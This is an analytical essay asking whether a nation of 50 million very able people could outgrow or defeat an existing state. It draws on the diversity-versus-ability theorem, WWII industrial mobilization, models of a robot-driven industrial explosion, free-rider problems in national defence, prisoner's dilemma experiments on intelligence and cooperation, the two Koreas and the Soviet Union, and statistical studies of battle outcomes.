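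In a 2004 paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that seems to show the opposite and is often summarized as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each person improves a solution until stuck, and then the next person continues from there. Nobody makes a solution worse or always finds the best one alone, but whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the wider population could improve on it. Hong and Page compare a team of top performers with a randomly chosen team of the same size. In a very large population, the top performers are all copies of the best type of problem solver, so they get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team includes people who can get past every obstacle.

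The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in a 2014 article, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She showed that the theorem as stated is true only if no two solutions are equally good, and argued that even with that condition added it is nearly trivial. It compares a team of clones with a team that, by assumption, always includes someone who can help. She also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

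The theorem is a weak argument against a nation of human geniuses, because millions of people would differ from one another, though it is more relevant to identical AI copies. It also assumes that nobody who works on a problem makes the solution worse, but most people could easily make a reactor design worse. Geniuses who all attended the same kind of school might still share blind spots. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that, among 68 countries, those whose people differ more in their values and beliefs tend to be more innovative. This is only a correlation, but it gives the geniuses a reason to encourage disagreement.

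### Learning every trade

Able people can also retrain when a country lacks a skill. In the LessWrong discussion *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one participant imagines a civilization of billions of digital copies of von Neumann. Another objects that identical copies would not be very useful until they had learned different jobs. The first replies that a copy who wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen more copies. One would spend a few months becoming an expert in chemical engineering, another would learn accounting and a third industrial automation. Then they would plan the factory together.

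The defender argues more broadly that intelligence is mainly the ability to work out what you don't already know. Von Neumann couldn't use SQL, a database language, because nobody had invented it yet, but he would surely have learned it quickly. The critic accepts that the copies could specialize, but thinks retraining them would cost money and take significant time. The defender expects it to take a couple of years and doesn't consider that long enough to matter.

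A couple of years could decide a war, though it may not matter to whether AI eventually transforms the economy. Los Alamos designed the atomic bomb in little more than two years. A few months also seems optimistic for some of the jobs. An excellent student might learn the theory of chemical engineering that fast, but running a plant safely takes experience of how real equipment fails. Nuclear weapons designers took up to ten years to learn the job, partly because they learned from test explosions, which were expensive and infrequent.

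Human geniuses could learn many trades at the same time. If 10 million people started training for 20,000 specialties on the same day, they would all be trained by the time the longest course ended. But in any specialty that none of them had practiced, they would have to hire foreign teachers or learn by trial and error.

The geniuses would also have to keep training successors. As the defender notes, once one AI has learned accounting, anyone who needs an accountant can use a copy of it. Every human successor has to learn it from the beginning. If a career lasts 40 years and the first ten go into training, about a quarter of the people in that specialty are trainees at any time. Geniuses who learned twice as fast would reduce this to an eighth.

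## How far can ability make up for missing factories, energy and materials?

People who have learned every trade still need buildings, machines, roads and power lines, which economists call capital. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or nearly $50,000 per person. Fifty million geniuses might start with no capital, with the world average per person, or with the factories of a rich country.

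### Bare land, an average share and a rich country

On bare land, the geniuses would have to import food until their first harvest, along with tents, medicine, fuel and tools. They would then need a port and some power stations before most other things, because heavy machinery arrives by ship and runs on electricity. Giving everyone the world's average amount of capital would cost about $2.4 trillion. Matching the American average would cost about $7.4 trillion, based on the $50 trillion figure for American fixed assets in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series about how fast an automated economy could grow. Remote work might pay for some of this. If the geniuses earned a tenth of the $5 trillion a year imagined earlier and spent it all on capital, they would reach the world average in about five years.

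Experienced builders with plenty of money still take years to finish large projects. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached mass production only at the end of 2024. An experienced Korean company began building the United Arab Emirates' first nuclear power station in 2012, and the station first produced electricity eight years later. Hyundai was much faster at Ulsan in South Korea, where it started a shipyard on an empty beach in 1972 and finished it in a little over two years while also building its first two tankers. But Hyundai had a loan from a British bank, and a Scottish shipbuilder supplied designs and trained its engineers.

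Ordinary factories take less time to build. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The geniuses could work on many projects at once, but a chip plant can't open without a steady power supply, so even a perfect plan would take several years.

With an average share of the world's capital, the geniuses would have farms, roads, steelworks and power stations about as good as a middling country's. They would probably start by expanding their power supply and their production of machine tools, which cut and shape parts for other machines. They would import advanced chips and any ores and fuels their land lacked. A country can't have 0.6% of every industry, because some industries have only a few factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Forethought doubts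 that any country could make such chips alone without a massive loss of productivity at first.

A rich industrial base would remove most of these delays, but its mix of industries would be wrong for rapid growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output and primary metals 0.6%. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* constructs from American data, they make up about 17% and 7%. Changing the mix takes time, and even if robots did all the work from tomorrow, the United States would need about four years to double its electricity supply. Tearing down surplus buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and the biggest surplus is in categories such as housing.

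### Arms, rubber and postwar recovery

The United States rapidly increased its weapons production during the Second World War. According to *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996), the country made 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944. It made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, more than Germany made in the entire war.

Most of this came from turning existing industry to new uses. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, reproduce production figures that show how uneven the growth was:

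| American output (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 630 | 1,842 | 2,805 |
| Explosives and ammunition | 424 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Shipbuilding | 375 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
| Aluminum | 189 | 561 | 474 |
| Steel | 171 | 202 | 197 |

When the United States mobilized for the Second World War, its aircraft output rose 28-fold while its steel output only doubled. It already had the steel, and could use it for tanks and ships instead of cars. It also had idle factories and workers, and the number of unemployed fell from 8 million in 1940 to fewer than 700,000 in 1944. Drawing on these reserves, the economy grew by about 18% a year from 1941 to 1943. Geniuses on bare land would have no steelworks to convert, and presumably no unemployed workers to draw on.

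Even so, rearmament took years. Only one in twelve of the aircraft the United States built between 1940 and the end of the war was complete when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to the economist Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025). Britain and France had begun ordering American planes and paying for new plants before France fell in 1940. The war economy didn't peak until November 1943.

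Field also finds that American manufacturing became less efficient. Output for a given amount of labor and capital fell 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. He blames shortages, hoarding and sudden changes in what factories had to make. Some economists doubt that efficiency fell, partly because wartime prices are hard to compare. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that aircraft plants with too little capacity for their orders became more productive by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism.

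Both findings can be true, since a plant may get steadily better at building one bomber and then have to start again with the next. Great ability would probably help most whenever the design changes, because workers who learn quickly lose less.

Rubber was a harder problem, because America had almost no source of its own. By April 1942, Japan had cut off nearly all natural rubber, a danger that had been widely foreseen (Field, 2025, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*). About 70% of rubber went into tires, for which there was no good substitute (Conversable Economist, 2026, *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good*). The government rationed gasoline to make people drive less and save their tires.

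Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, so the main task was to build the plants. The West Virginia Encyclopedia describes one that could make 90,000 tons a year. Construction of its first unit for butadiene, a main ingredient, started in April 1942, and the unit was running by January 1943. That was very fast, but two large companies built the plant, and they could draw on the rest of American industry for supplies. According to NIST's *Launching the Synthetic Rubber Industry*, the United States spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb. Ability could replace the missing material only at enormous expense, and nine months of shortage would be dangerous for a country with a weaker army.

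West Germany and Japan are the usual examples of skilled people rebuilding a ruined country. West German manufacturing output grew by about 10% a year in the 1950s, and Japan's whole economy grew almost as fast from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. But despite the bombing, West German industry had more capital per worker in 1950 than in 1939, partly because the Nazi government had invested heavily in arms production.

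Both countries also depended on outsiders. *Germany and the Political Economy of the Marshall Plan, 1947-52* argues that American aid mostly helped start the recovery, which depended more on letting European countries specialize and trade with one another again. Japan bought foreign technology and imported nearly all its oil, and American military orders during the Korean War helped pay for its imports. Even the vast Soviet Union had needed outside supplies to fight Germany. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, it received millions of tons of raw materials and thousands of machine tools. These cases are good evidence that skilled people can rebuild quickly, provided much of their industry survives and others will trade with them.

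### How long would it take to catch up?

Suppose the nation starts with a share s of world output and grows at a rate g, while everyone else grows at g₀. It produces as much as the rest of the world combined after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + g₀))

years. The fraction (1 − s)/s is how many times larger the rest of the world is at the start, and the bottom line measures how fast the nation closes the gap. The table assumes 3% growth elsewhere, and its figures are illustrations.

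| Starting share of world output | 10% growth | 30% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (less than a dollar a day per person) | 140 years | 40 years | 14 years |
| 0.6% (world average for 50 million people) | 78 years | 22 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| 3.7% (American average for 50 million people) | 50 years | 14 years | 5 years |

The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. Starting about 370 times richer, as in the bottom row compared with the top, cuts the time by less than two-thirds, while growing by 100% instead of 10% cuts it by nine-tenths. This is the most hopeful result for a nation that starts poor, if it can grow that fast.

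Catching up with one country takes less time. If the existing state produces seven times as much as the geniuses and grows by 3% a year, the geniuses match its output after about 30 years of 10% annual growth, 8 years of 30% growth or 3 years of 100% growth.

Some countries have grown by 10% a year, but only for a few decades at most, and they relied heavily on copying richer countries. The geniuses would have to keep it up for about 70 years, long after they had run out of things to copy. If each dollar of yearly output requires three dollars of capital, and 5% of the capital wears out each year, they would also have to invest 45% of everything the country produces. Growing by 30% a year would mean investing 105%, which is impossible. A country could grow that fast only by making its capital much more productive.

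A second obstacle is the small number of workers. To match everyone else's output, each of the 50 million would have to produce about 160 times as much as the average person elsewhere. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI giving good instructions to human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Geniuses might achieve a similar increase without AI, but that would still be far short of 160 times, so machines would have to do nearly all the work.

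### Factories that build factories

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder explains why robots could make such growth possible. Today, a country that builds too many factories runs out of people to work in them. If robots can do the work, factories can build the robots, and the country can reinvest most of its output. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Working day and night, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks.

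If $100 of factories and robots can make $75 of new ones in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the owners reinvest everything, the economy grows by 75% a year. Binder does the same calculation for 402 industries, using government tables of what each one buys from the others, such as how much electricity goes into aluminum and how much aluminum goes into aircraft. In that calculation, the economy doubles about once a year with the production methods of 2017.

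*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth of about 80% a year if factories run around the clock except for normal stoppages and all output is reinvested. The estimate allows for construction delays, poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. If the factories never stopped, growth would be about 160%. A rate of 100% therefore requires robots to do practically everything, machines to run almost without a break, and people to consume next to nothing. If people consumed a more normal share, growth would be 26% to 38% a year at realistic working hours, so 30% is a reasonable guess for a fully automated economy under those conditions.

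Better production methods could speed this up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling might take only four to eight months if builders redesigned factories for robots and made cheap equipment that didn't have to last. Electricity would then be the main obstacle, because an energy source can't grow faster than it produces the energy to build more of itself. For example, if a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 units a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that in an economy that ran on today's solar panels, the power industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself. Very thin panels designed to last one year might do so in days or weeks, but they would need materials that nobody yet uses on a large scale.

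An automated industry could also start small. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put part of each year's output into robot factories, which then reinvest everything they make. The robot factories match the original economy in about five years if investors put in 13% of output, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. A small group of rich clients might therefore be enough for a poor nation of geniuses to start such an industry.

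But the calculation depends on AI that can do any human job, which geniuses on bare land would have to invent or buy. It also depends on almost no work still needing people. Binder points out that if people have to do one task in 20, output can still grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. By the same reasoning, 50 million people who started at the world average for output per person could match everyone else's combined output only if machines did more than 99% of the work. If they started at the American average, machines would need to do about 96%.

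Some industries may also grow more slowly than their size suggests. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the hardest part. Chips are a small part of total spending, so a shortage of one irreplaceable machine could easily go unnoticed in tables measured in dollars.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

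Situational Awareness, a widely read 2024 essay series, predicted that growth of tens of percent a year would put the leader in superintelligent AI far ahead within a decade. At 30% growth, a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, would overtake the rest of the world combined in about five years. A country with 1% would need 20 years, so the prediction applies much better to a superpower than to a small nation.

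Forethought's essay considers a stronger possibility, in which growth itself keeps getting faster. Once output can buy more robot workers, a bigger economy can do more research and expand faster. The essay uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. If all countries have the same k and don't trade, the largest one eventually produces almost everything.

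A small nation of geniuses with 0.6% of world output would therefore grow far more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its ability made k about 160 times higher. Forethought finds that trade creates the same problem for large countries. The United States could outgrow any other single country, but if the others traded freely with one another, they would together have 75% of world output and grow faster. So a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the same rise would give the 50 million geniuses only about 5%.

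Cutting off trade would also reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines everyone's output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. A country that already produced more than half the world's output might accept this, since it could soon recover and pull ahead. A country of fifty million people would probably lose much more than the others, because a small country makes less of what it needs.

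Forethought considers copying by other countries the most serious objection to the idea that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can take its products apart, hire its people or learn from its example that something is possible. Japan and China grew quickly this way. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell to everyone. Most of the world's factories and workers are abroad, so American AI might end up teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A nation of geniuses could hardly make that effort if it paid for its first factories by selling its expertise.

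A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is much more optimistic about small countries, and argues that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest with a lead of years, or perhaps months, in self-improving AI. If AI systems held all the secrets, rivals could no longer recruit human spies or wait for employees to talk. Copying might also be too slow. For example, if the leader brings out a new generation of robots every six months and a rival needs a year to copy one, the rival is always two generations behind. But the argument assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a strong trade embargo, and a small country is much more vulnerable to both. The secrecy also depends on AI doing the work, whereas 50 million human geniuses would include people willing to talk.

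Even a large lead in intelligence might not produce a lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to build robots. A country with many factories and few obstacles to construction might make better use of a slightly worse AI.

### Waiting for electricity

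Companies that build AI data centers have money, talent and a strong reason to hurry, but they still have to wait for power and chips. Situational Awareness predicts that electricity will limit the largest data centers more than chips will. It estimates that a trillion-dollar data center would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier. Chips were also scarce that year, partly because TSMC couldn't expand its packaging lines, which join processors to memory, fast enough to meet demand.

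Much of the wait for electricity comes from rules. Situational Awareness notes that China added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American projects could spend ten years on permits and reviews. A new country could write simpler rules, but it would find the wait for equipment harder to shorten, because turbines and transformers come from a limited number of factories, which take years to expand.

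Clever people can sometimes avoid long waits for buildings and power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a data center with 100,000 advanced chips running in Memphis in 122 days. It moved into an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers so it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection. But it relied on a factory, turbines and a gas pipeline that others had already built.

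## Would very able people govern themselves and fight well together?

A country also needs people who will pay for its factories and power lines, and fight for them if somebody attacks. In *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a country of rational people at war with barbarians who know nothing about probability but expect a reward in the afterlife for courage. The barbarians obey their leader and burn shirkers at the stake. The rational citizens see no benefit in dying, so they hope that other people will fight. At home, each of them keeps food that the army could have eaten, because one person's share won't decide the war.

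Many people would conclude that the barbarians must win. Yudkowsky thinks citizens who lose this way aren't being very rational, since they can all see what is about to happen.

### Why each person would rather stay at home

Economists call this a free-rider problem, because people who don't help to defend a country are protected as much as those who do. Suppose, for illustration, that staying independent is worth 100 to each citizen and being conquered is worth 0. The army needs one person in ten, and serving is worth −60 to a soldier because of the danger and hardship. One soldier more or less doesn't change who wins. The table shows what someone called up to fight can expect.

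| Choice | Enough others fight | Too few others fight |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40 | −60 |
| Run away, with no punishment | 100 | 0 |
| Run away, with a punishment of 80 if the country survives | 20 | 0 |

Without punishment, running away is better by 60 whatever the others do. But if everyone runs away, everyone gets 0, which is less than even the soldiers get from a successful defense.

Yudkowsky's main remedy is a lottery. Before the draw, each citizen has a one in ten chance of serving, so the plan is worth 94 on average and everyone has a reason to agree to it. Those chosen will then want to back out, so the agreement has to bind them in advance. Yudkowsky suggests that citizens could agree to give the chosen soldiers drugs for courage and to shoot any who run. His lottery depends on people choosing it for themselves. He doesn't defend conscription as governments have practiced it, and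 thinks the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid fighting in Vietnam were right.

He treats orders the same way. If soldiers know a better way to make group decisions than obeying a captain, they should use it. Otherwise, they should commit to obeying the captain even when they disagree, because an uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered. But one of his readers suggested that soldiers should disobey an order when following it would be worse than everyone doing as they liked.

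Yudkowsky also hopes that threats would seldom be necessary, because people care about one another and their reputations. He adds that someone who reasons the same way as thousands of others should choose as if deciding for all of them, so staying at home amounts to choosing defeat. AI systems that could read one another's code might rely on this reasoning, but people can't be sure how their neighbors think. He still expects enough volunteers, provided schools don't teach children that rational people leave the fighting to others.

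As the last row of the table shows, a conquered country can't punish its deserters, so a soldier who expects defeat has no reason to fear the firing squad. With these numbers, fighting is the better choice only for someone who thinks there is more than a 75% chance that enough others will fight. Doubling the punishment lowers that threshold to 37.5%, but even the harshest punishment can't lower it to zero. Soldiers in an established army can judge their comrades by past wars and years of training together. Soldiers in a new army have little such experience to go on, however well they understand the table.

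One of Yudkowsky's readers suspected that fighting ability falls as a society becomes more rational and recovers only at a very high level of rationality. On this view, a country with the values of modern Harvard would lose to one with the values of 13th-century Mongolia, other things being equal. Another reader found this plausible but far from obvious, since more rational societies have better science and richer economies. Neither had any data. The geniuses could be at any level of rationality in this sense, because technical ability doesn't make people willing to follow orders.

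A cruder worry, that clever soldiers would think for too long, is misplaced because good reasoners don't wait for proof when waiting could kill them. In Popular Science's *How Would The Nation Of Rationalia Defend Itself?*, a short story by Kelsey Atherton, an evidence-loving army watches a swarm of drones for a month without deciding that it is dangerous, and then the drones explode and kill half the unit. Even a 10% chance that the drones were armed would have justified taking cover, as long as doing so did less than a tenth of the harm of an attack.

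### Cooperation in the laboratory

Experiments give some evidence on whether able people cooperate better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave British university students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play a game. They put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions, without telling anyone how they had chosen the groups. The 792 participants included some whom the researchers sorted by personality instead, or not at all.

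The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person version of the free-rider problem. Each player gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 12 and the other gets 50. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Then everyone played a new game with a different partner.

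Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then rose to 80–90% among the high scorers and stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. The low scorers were slightly more likely to break off cooperation that was going well, for a gain of only two points, and the effect of these lapses grew as partners responded to them. Agreeable people cooperated more at first, but that difference soon faded.

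Older experiments support the same conclusion. Garett Jones's *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008) compared prisoner's dilemma experiments at many American universities and found that cooperation was 5–8% higher for every additional 100 points in a university's average SAT score. This somewhat supports his view that able populations cooperate better, though universities also differ in other ways.

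High scorers' cooperation also depended on how long the game was likely to last. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers. Shorter games make trust riskier. If some players always defect and the others cooperate until a partner defects, cooperating at the start is the better choice once about one partner in six will cooperate too, but in the shorter games the share must be more than one in three. Abler players may even be worse partners when there is only one round, as the experiment in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner’s dilemma game* found.

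The results are therefore more encouraging for government than for battle. Neighbors who pay taxes to the same town for thirty years have plenty of time to reward and punish one another. Soldiers who may die next week don't have that much time, and able soldiers might realize this sooner than less able ones.

A second study makes the geniuses' advantage look smaller. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups, using 214 people in Germany. In roughly the first 20 games, high scorers playing together cooperated about 10% more often than the mixed groups. After that there was no significant difference, because the low scorers in the mixed groups had learned to cooperate. An existing state is also a mixed group, and its people have had generations of practice, so the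 geniuses may not cooperate much better than they do. The experiment can't settle this, because its high scorers had IQs of only 102 to 127.

### When people want different agreements

Players in the prisoner's dilemma can easily see what they should agree on. Choosing a government is harder, because people who all want one may want different ones. Proto and colleagues also used a game with this problem, the battle of the sexes. The two players prefer different outcomes, each worth 48 to the player who prefers it and 25 to the other, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. High scorers were better at taking turns, but the two groups agreed about equally often and earned about the same.

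High scorers did better when the game included a good compromise. In that version, a player could get 52 by winning, but two players who compromised got 48 each. High scorers compromised more often than low scorers, and the difference grew as they played, with high scorers compromising more and low scorers less. This suggests geniuses would be good at finding a settlement that gives everyone nearly what they want, if one exists.

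Very able people might compromise less if they thought they were cleverer than the other side. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which some players saw how their test score compared with their partner's. In the battle of the sexes, where both players gain by agreeing but prefer different outcomes, the higher scorers then tried to force their preferred outcome, and pairs agreed less often. However, the higher scorers gave way more often when the favored player got 48 and the other only 12. In the prisoner's dilemma, opening-round cooperation was about 15 percentage points lower by the tenth game than among players who hadn't seen the comparison. This was mainly because of the higher scorers, but they learned from their mistake and the gap closed. Real differences in ability would be smaller in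 a nation of geniuses, but people could still wrongly believe they were cleverer than their opponents.

### Why a good plan may not be enough

A government that drafts soldiers by lottery needs a list of who lives where, doctors to examine recruits, officers whom strangers will obey, and courts whose rulings people accept even when they lose. These institutions work partly because they have worked before. People pay taxes because they expect others to pay, and soldiers trust a commander who has brought people home alive. A new general has no such record, however brilliant.

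High ability could even make politics harder. A clever official can make a better case for a wasteful department, and a clever lawyer can find more ways around the draft. Good reasoning settles arguments about facts, such as whether a bridge will hold, but it is much less useful when two regions both want the bridge, because each can argue its case well.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes poor countries whose cities lack clean water. Engineers know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

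Adam Elkus makes a similar argument about war in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin needed to know who would fight and who would collaborate. He had a dictator's power and a large spy service, but informants, spies and officers all passed on what their superiors wanted to hear. Elkus thinks clever people are especially likely to underestimate such problems, because they assume their cleverness ought to give them power over others.

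Some of these examples are weaker evidence against the geniuses than others. On bare land there would be no water gangs and no old pipes to dig up, so the first few decisions might be unusually easy. Opposition would come later, once people owned houses and businesses that a new plan could damage. Putin's mistake seems to be better evidence against punishing critics than against intelligence. The existing state also faces these human problems. Elkus points out that American public health experts failed to get many people to wear masks during the COVID pandemic. He also accepts that none of his objections decisively refutes the fear of an AI takeover.

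Defenders of the geniuses can also reply that people invented every institution we have, and that able people are probably better at inventing them. Garett Jones found that countries with a high-scoring top 5% have more secure property rights, which fits this argument, although good government also improves schools, which could raise scores.

### Two Koreas and the Soviet Union

Korea shows how much institutions can matter when talent is similar. The United States and the Soviet Union divided it in 1945, leaving people with the same language and history under two very different governments. The North began with most of the heavy industry and electricity. By 2025, its income per head was 1.87 million won, about 3.6% of the South's (The Korea Times, 2026). These figures are estimates by South Korea's central bank, because the North doesn't publish official ones (CNA, *North Korea growth topped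 3% for third straight year in 2025*, 2026).

The two Koreas offer one of the best comparisons between countries, but they differ in more than their institutions. Figures in the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* show that in 2024 the South had twice as many people as the North and nearly 490 times as much foreign trade. Some of the trade gap comes from the North's own policies and some from sanctions. Many North Koreans also grew up malnourished, so the two populations may no longer be equally healthy or able. Foreign armies installed both governments, so the comparison can't show what kind of government able people would choose.

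It is also better evidence about wealth than about war. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and its government can make people fight far from home. CNA cites a Ukrainian estimate that fighting in Russia's Kursk region killed or wounded more than 7,000 North Korean soldiers. Institutions that keep a country poor can still be good at getting people to obey, which is roughly the advantage Yudkowsky's barbarians have.

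The Soviet Union had some of the world's best scientists. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in 1961. In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, while helping a plywood business use its machines efficiently, invented linear programming, a way of getting the most out of limited resources. The method was very well suited to a planned economy, but Soviet planners made little use of it for decades. Factory managers also had a reason to hide what their factories could do, because planners usually raised a factory's target after a good year. By American estimates, Soviet consumption per person in the mid-1970s was about a third of the American level.

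This is a weaker comparison than Korea. Russia was much poorer than the United States before the revolution, lost around 27 million people in the Second World War, and then spent a far larger share of its output on its armed forces than the United States did. That military spending contributed to shortages in its shops, but by the 1970s Russia had roughly matched America's nuclear forces.

A comparison within Soviet science avoids some of these problems. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology fell badly behind. Physicists had more freedom, partly because Stalin needed them to build the bomb. There is no reason to think Soviet biologists were much less able than Soviet physicists, so politics probably explains most of the difference.

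Neither country shows what would have happened if everyone had been a genius. Much abler people might have repaired a bad system sooner, but understanding what is wrong with a government doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spent years calling for political reform, and in 1980 the government sent him into internal exile.

### Design, agreement and time

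The geniuses could fail to design good institutions, agree on them, or get them working before a war began. Design is probably the easiest of these tasks. They could study every existing constitution, copy what works and test their drafts by looking for loopholes. Ordinary countries have done this quickly. In 1787, 55 delegates wrote the United States Constitution in less than four months. They wanted partly to solve a free-rider problem, since Congress could previously only ask the states for money and soldiers, and the states often didn't send them.

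Agreement took longer, because the Constitution needed the approval of nine states, which took another nine months. New York approved it by 30 votes to 27, and Rhode Island didn't approve it until 1790. The delegates had also left slavery in place to keep the southern states in the union, and the country fought a civil war over it 74 years after they met. Many delegates were extremely able, but they represented people with opposed interests. A nation of geniuses could agree faster if its people wanted similar things, but their ability is no reason to expect that.

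Getting institutions to work can take longer still. Japan's reformers took power in 1868 and copied foreign models freely. They introduced conscription in 1873, used the new army to put down a samurai rebellion in 1877, and defeated China in 1895. Even this very fast rise took 27 years, and Japan already had officials, taxes and more than 30 million people when it began. Geniuses could shorten work that depends on learning, such as training officers, but they would have more trouble building trust quickly, because people need time to see whether a court is fair or a government pays its debts.

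Israel declared independence on May 14, 1948, and survived an invasion by its neighbors' armies that began the next day. But the militia that became the core of its army dated from 1920, and the Jewish community already had an elected assembly, schools and a way of raising money. Fifty million geniuses who suddenly appeared somewhere would have none of this, and would have to persuade one another to fight while still deciding who was in charge. The 100 million in Amodei's June essay wouldn't face this problem, because their nation already has a government and an army.

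## How often does a technological lead win wars?

A country with a working government and army can still lose to one with fewer resources. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, reports that the materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars. Resources can still matter, because this figure leaves out disputes that never became wars. When one country is clearly much stronger, the other usually gives in without a fight. Wars tend to be between sides closely matched overall, often because the poorer one cares more about the result.

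The results of single battles are better evidence of how well armies fight than the results of wars, because a country can win most of its battles and still give up the war.

### Hundreds of battles

In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long used records of 381 battles fought between 1904 and 1982. They divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's, so a low ratio means the attacker fought well. They then looked for factors that correlated with low ratios in the 223 battles that had complete data.

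Having more troops, tanks or aircraft in a battle made no clear difference. Armies did better if their country had more years of schooling per person, and worse if it had recently had more coups than its opponent. Troops, weapons and democracy together accounted for only 4% of the variation in results. Adding schooling, coups and each side's main religion, a rough stand-in for culture, raised this to 42%. Most of the increase came from religion, but its two strongest effects rest on very few countries. One comes from comparing the United States with Japan and North Korea, and the other from comparing Israel with its Arab opponents, so both may reflect something about these countries other than culture.

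The records also contain many mistakes. In 1984, reviewers for the US Army found errors in two-thirds of the 159 entries they checked. The Army corrected some of them, but Biddle and Long still found that 6 of the 33 figures they checked were wrong by at least 20%. Random errors tend to make real effects look smaller, so numbers and weapons may matter more than these results suggest.

Beckley added income per head to the same data. The richer side did consistently better, and the effects of schooling and military spending per soldier disappeared. Beckley thinks rich countries have more reliable equipment, can afford more training and have more people who know how to manage large organizations. In 1850 Britain's economy was only half the size of India's, but its income per head was four times as high, and this helped it dominate India. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with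 machine guns killed about 11,000 opponents and lost 49 soldiers.

This is discouraging for geniuses on bare land, who would start with almost no income. But it doesn't show that ability is useless in war, because years of ordinary schooling are a poor measure of exceptional ability. Also, if education makes a country richer and wealth makes its army better, comparing countries with the same income hides that benefit. The result is also a little fragile, because the effect of development was no longer clear when Beckley measured it by steel production or energy use and took religion into account.

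Wealth per head may matter more than size. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, subtracts what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its people, and finds that the remainder predicts the results of great-power wars better than total resources do. Multiplying total output by output per head gives a rough measure of this remainder. By that measure, 50 million geniuses could match a state of 350 million if they produced about 2.6 times as much per head, rather than the seven times needed to match its total output.

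### Why the same weapons perform differently

Neither study of battles directly tests the effect of a technological lead, because the records give the number of tanks but not their quality. Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004) looks more closely at force employment, which is how an army uses its troops and weapons. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle grouped existing explanations of victory under numbers, technology and force employment.

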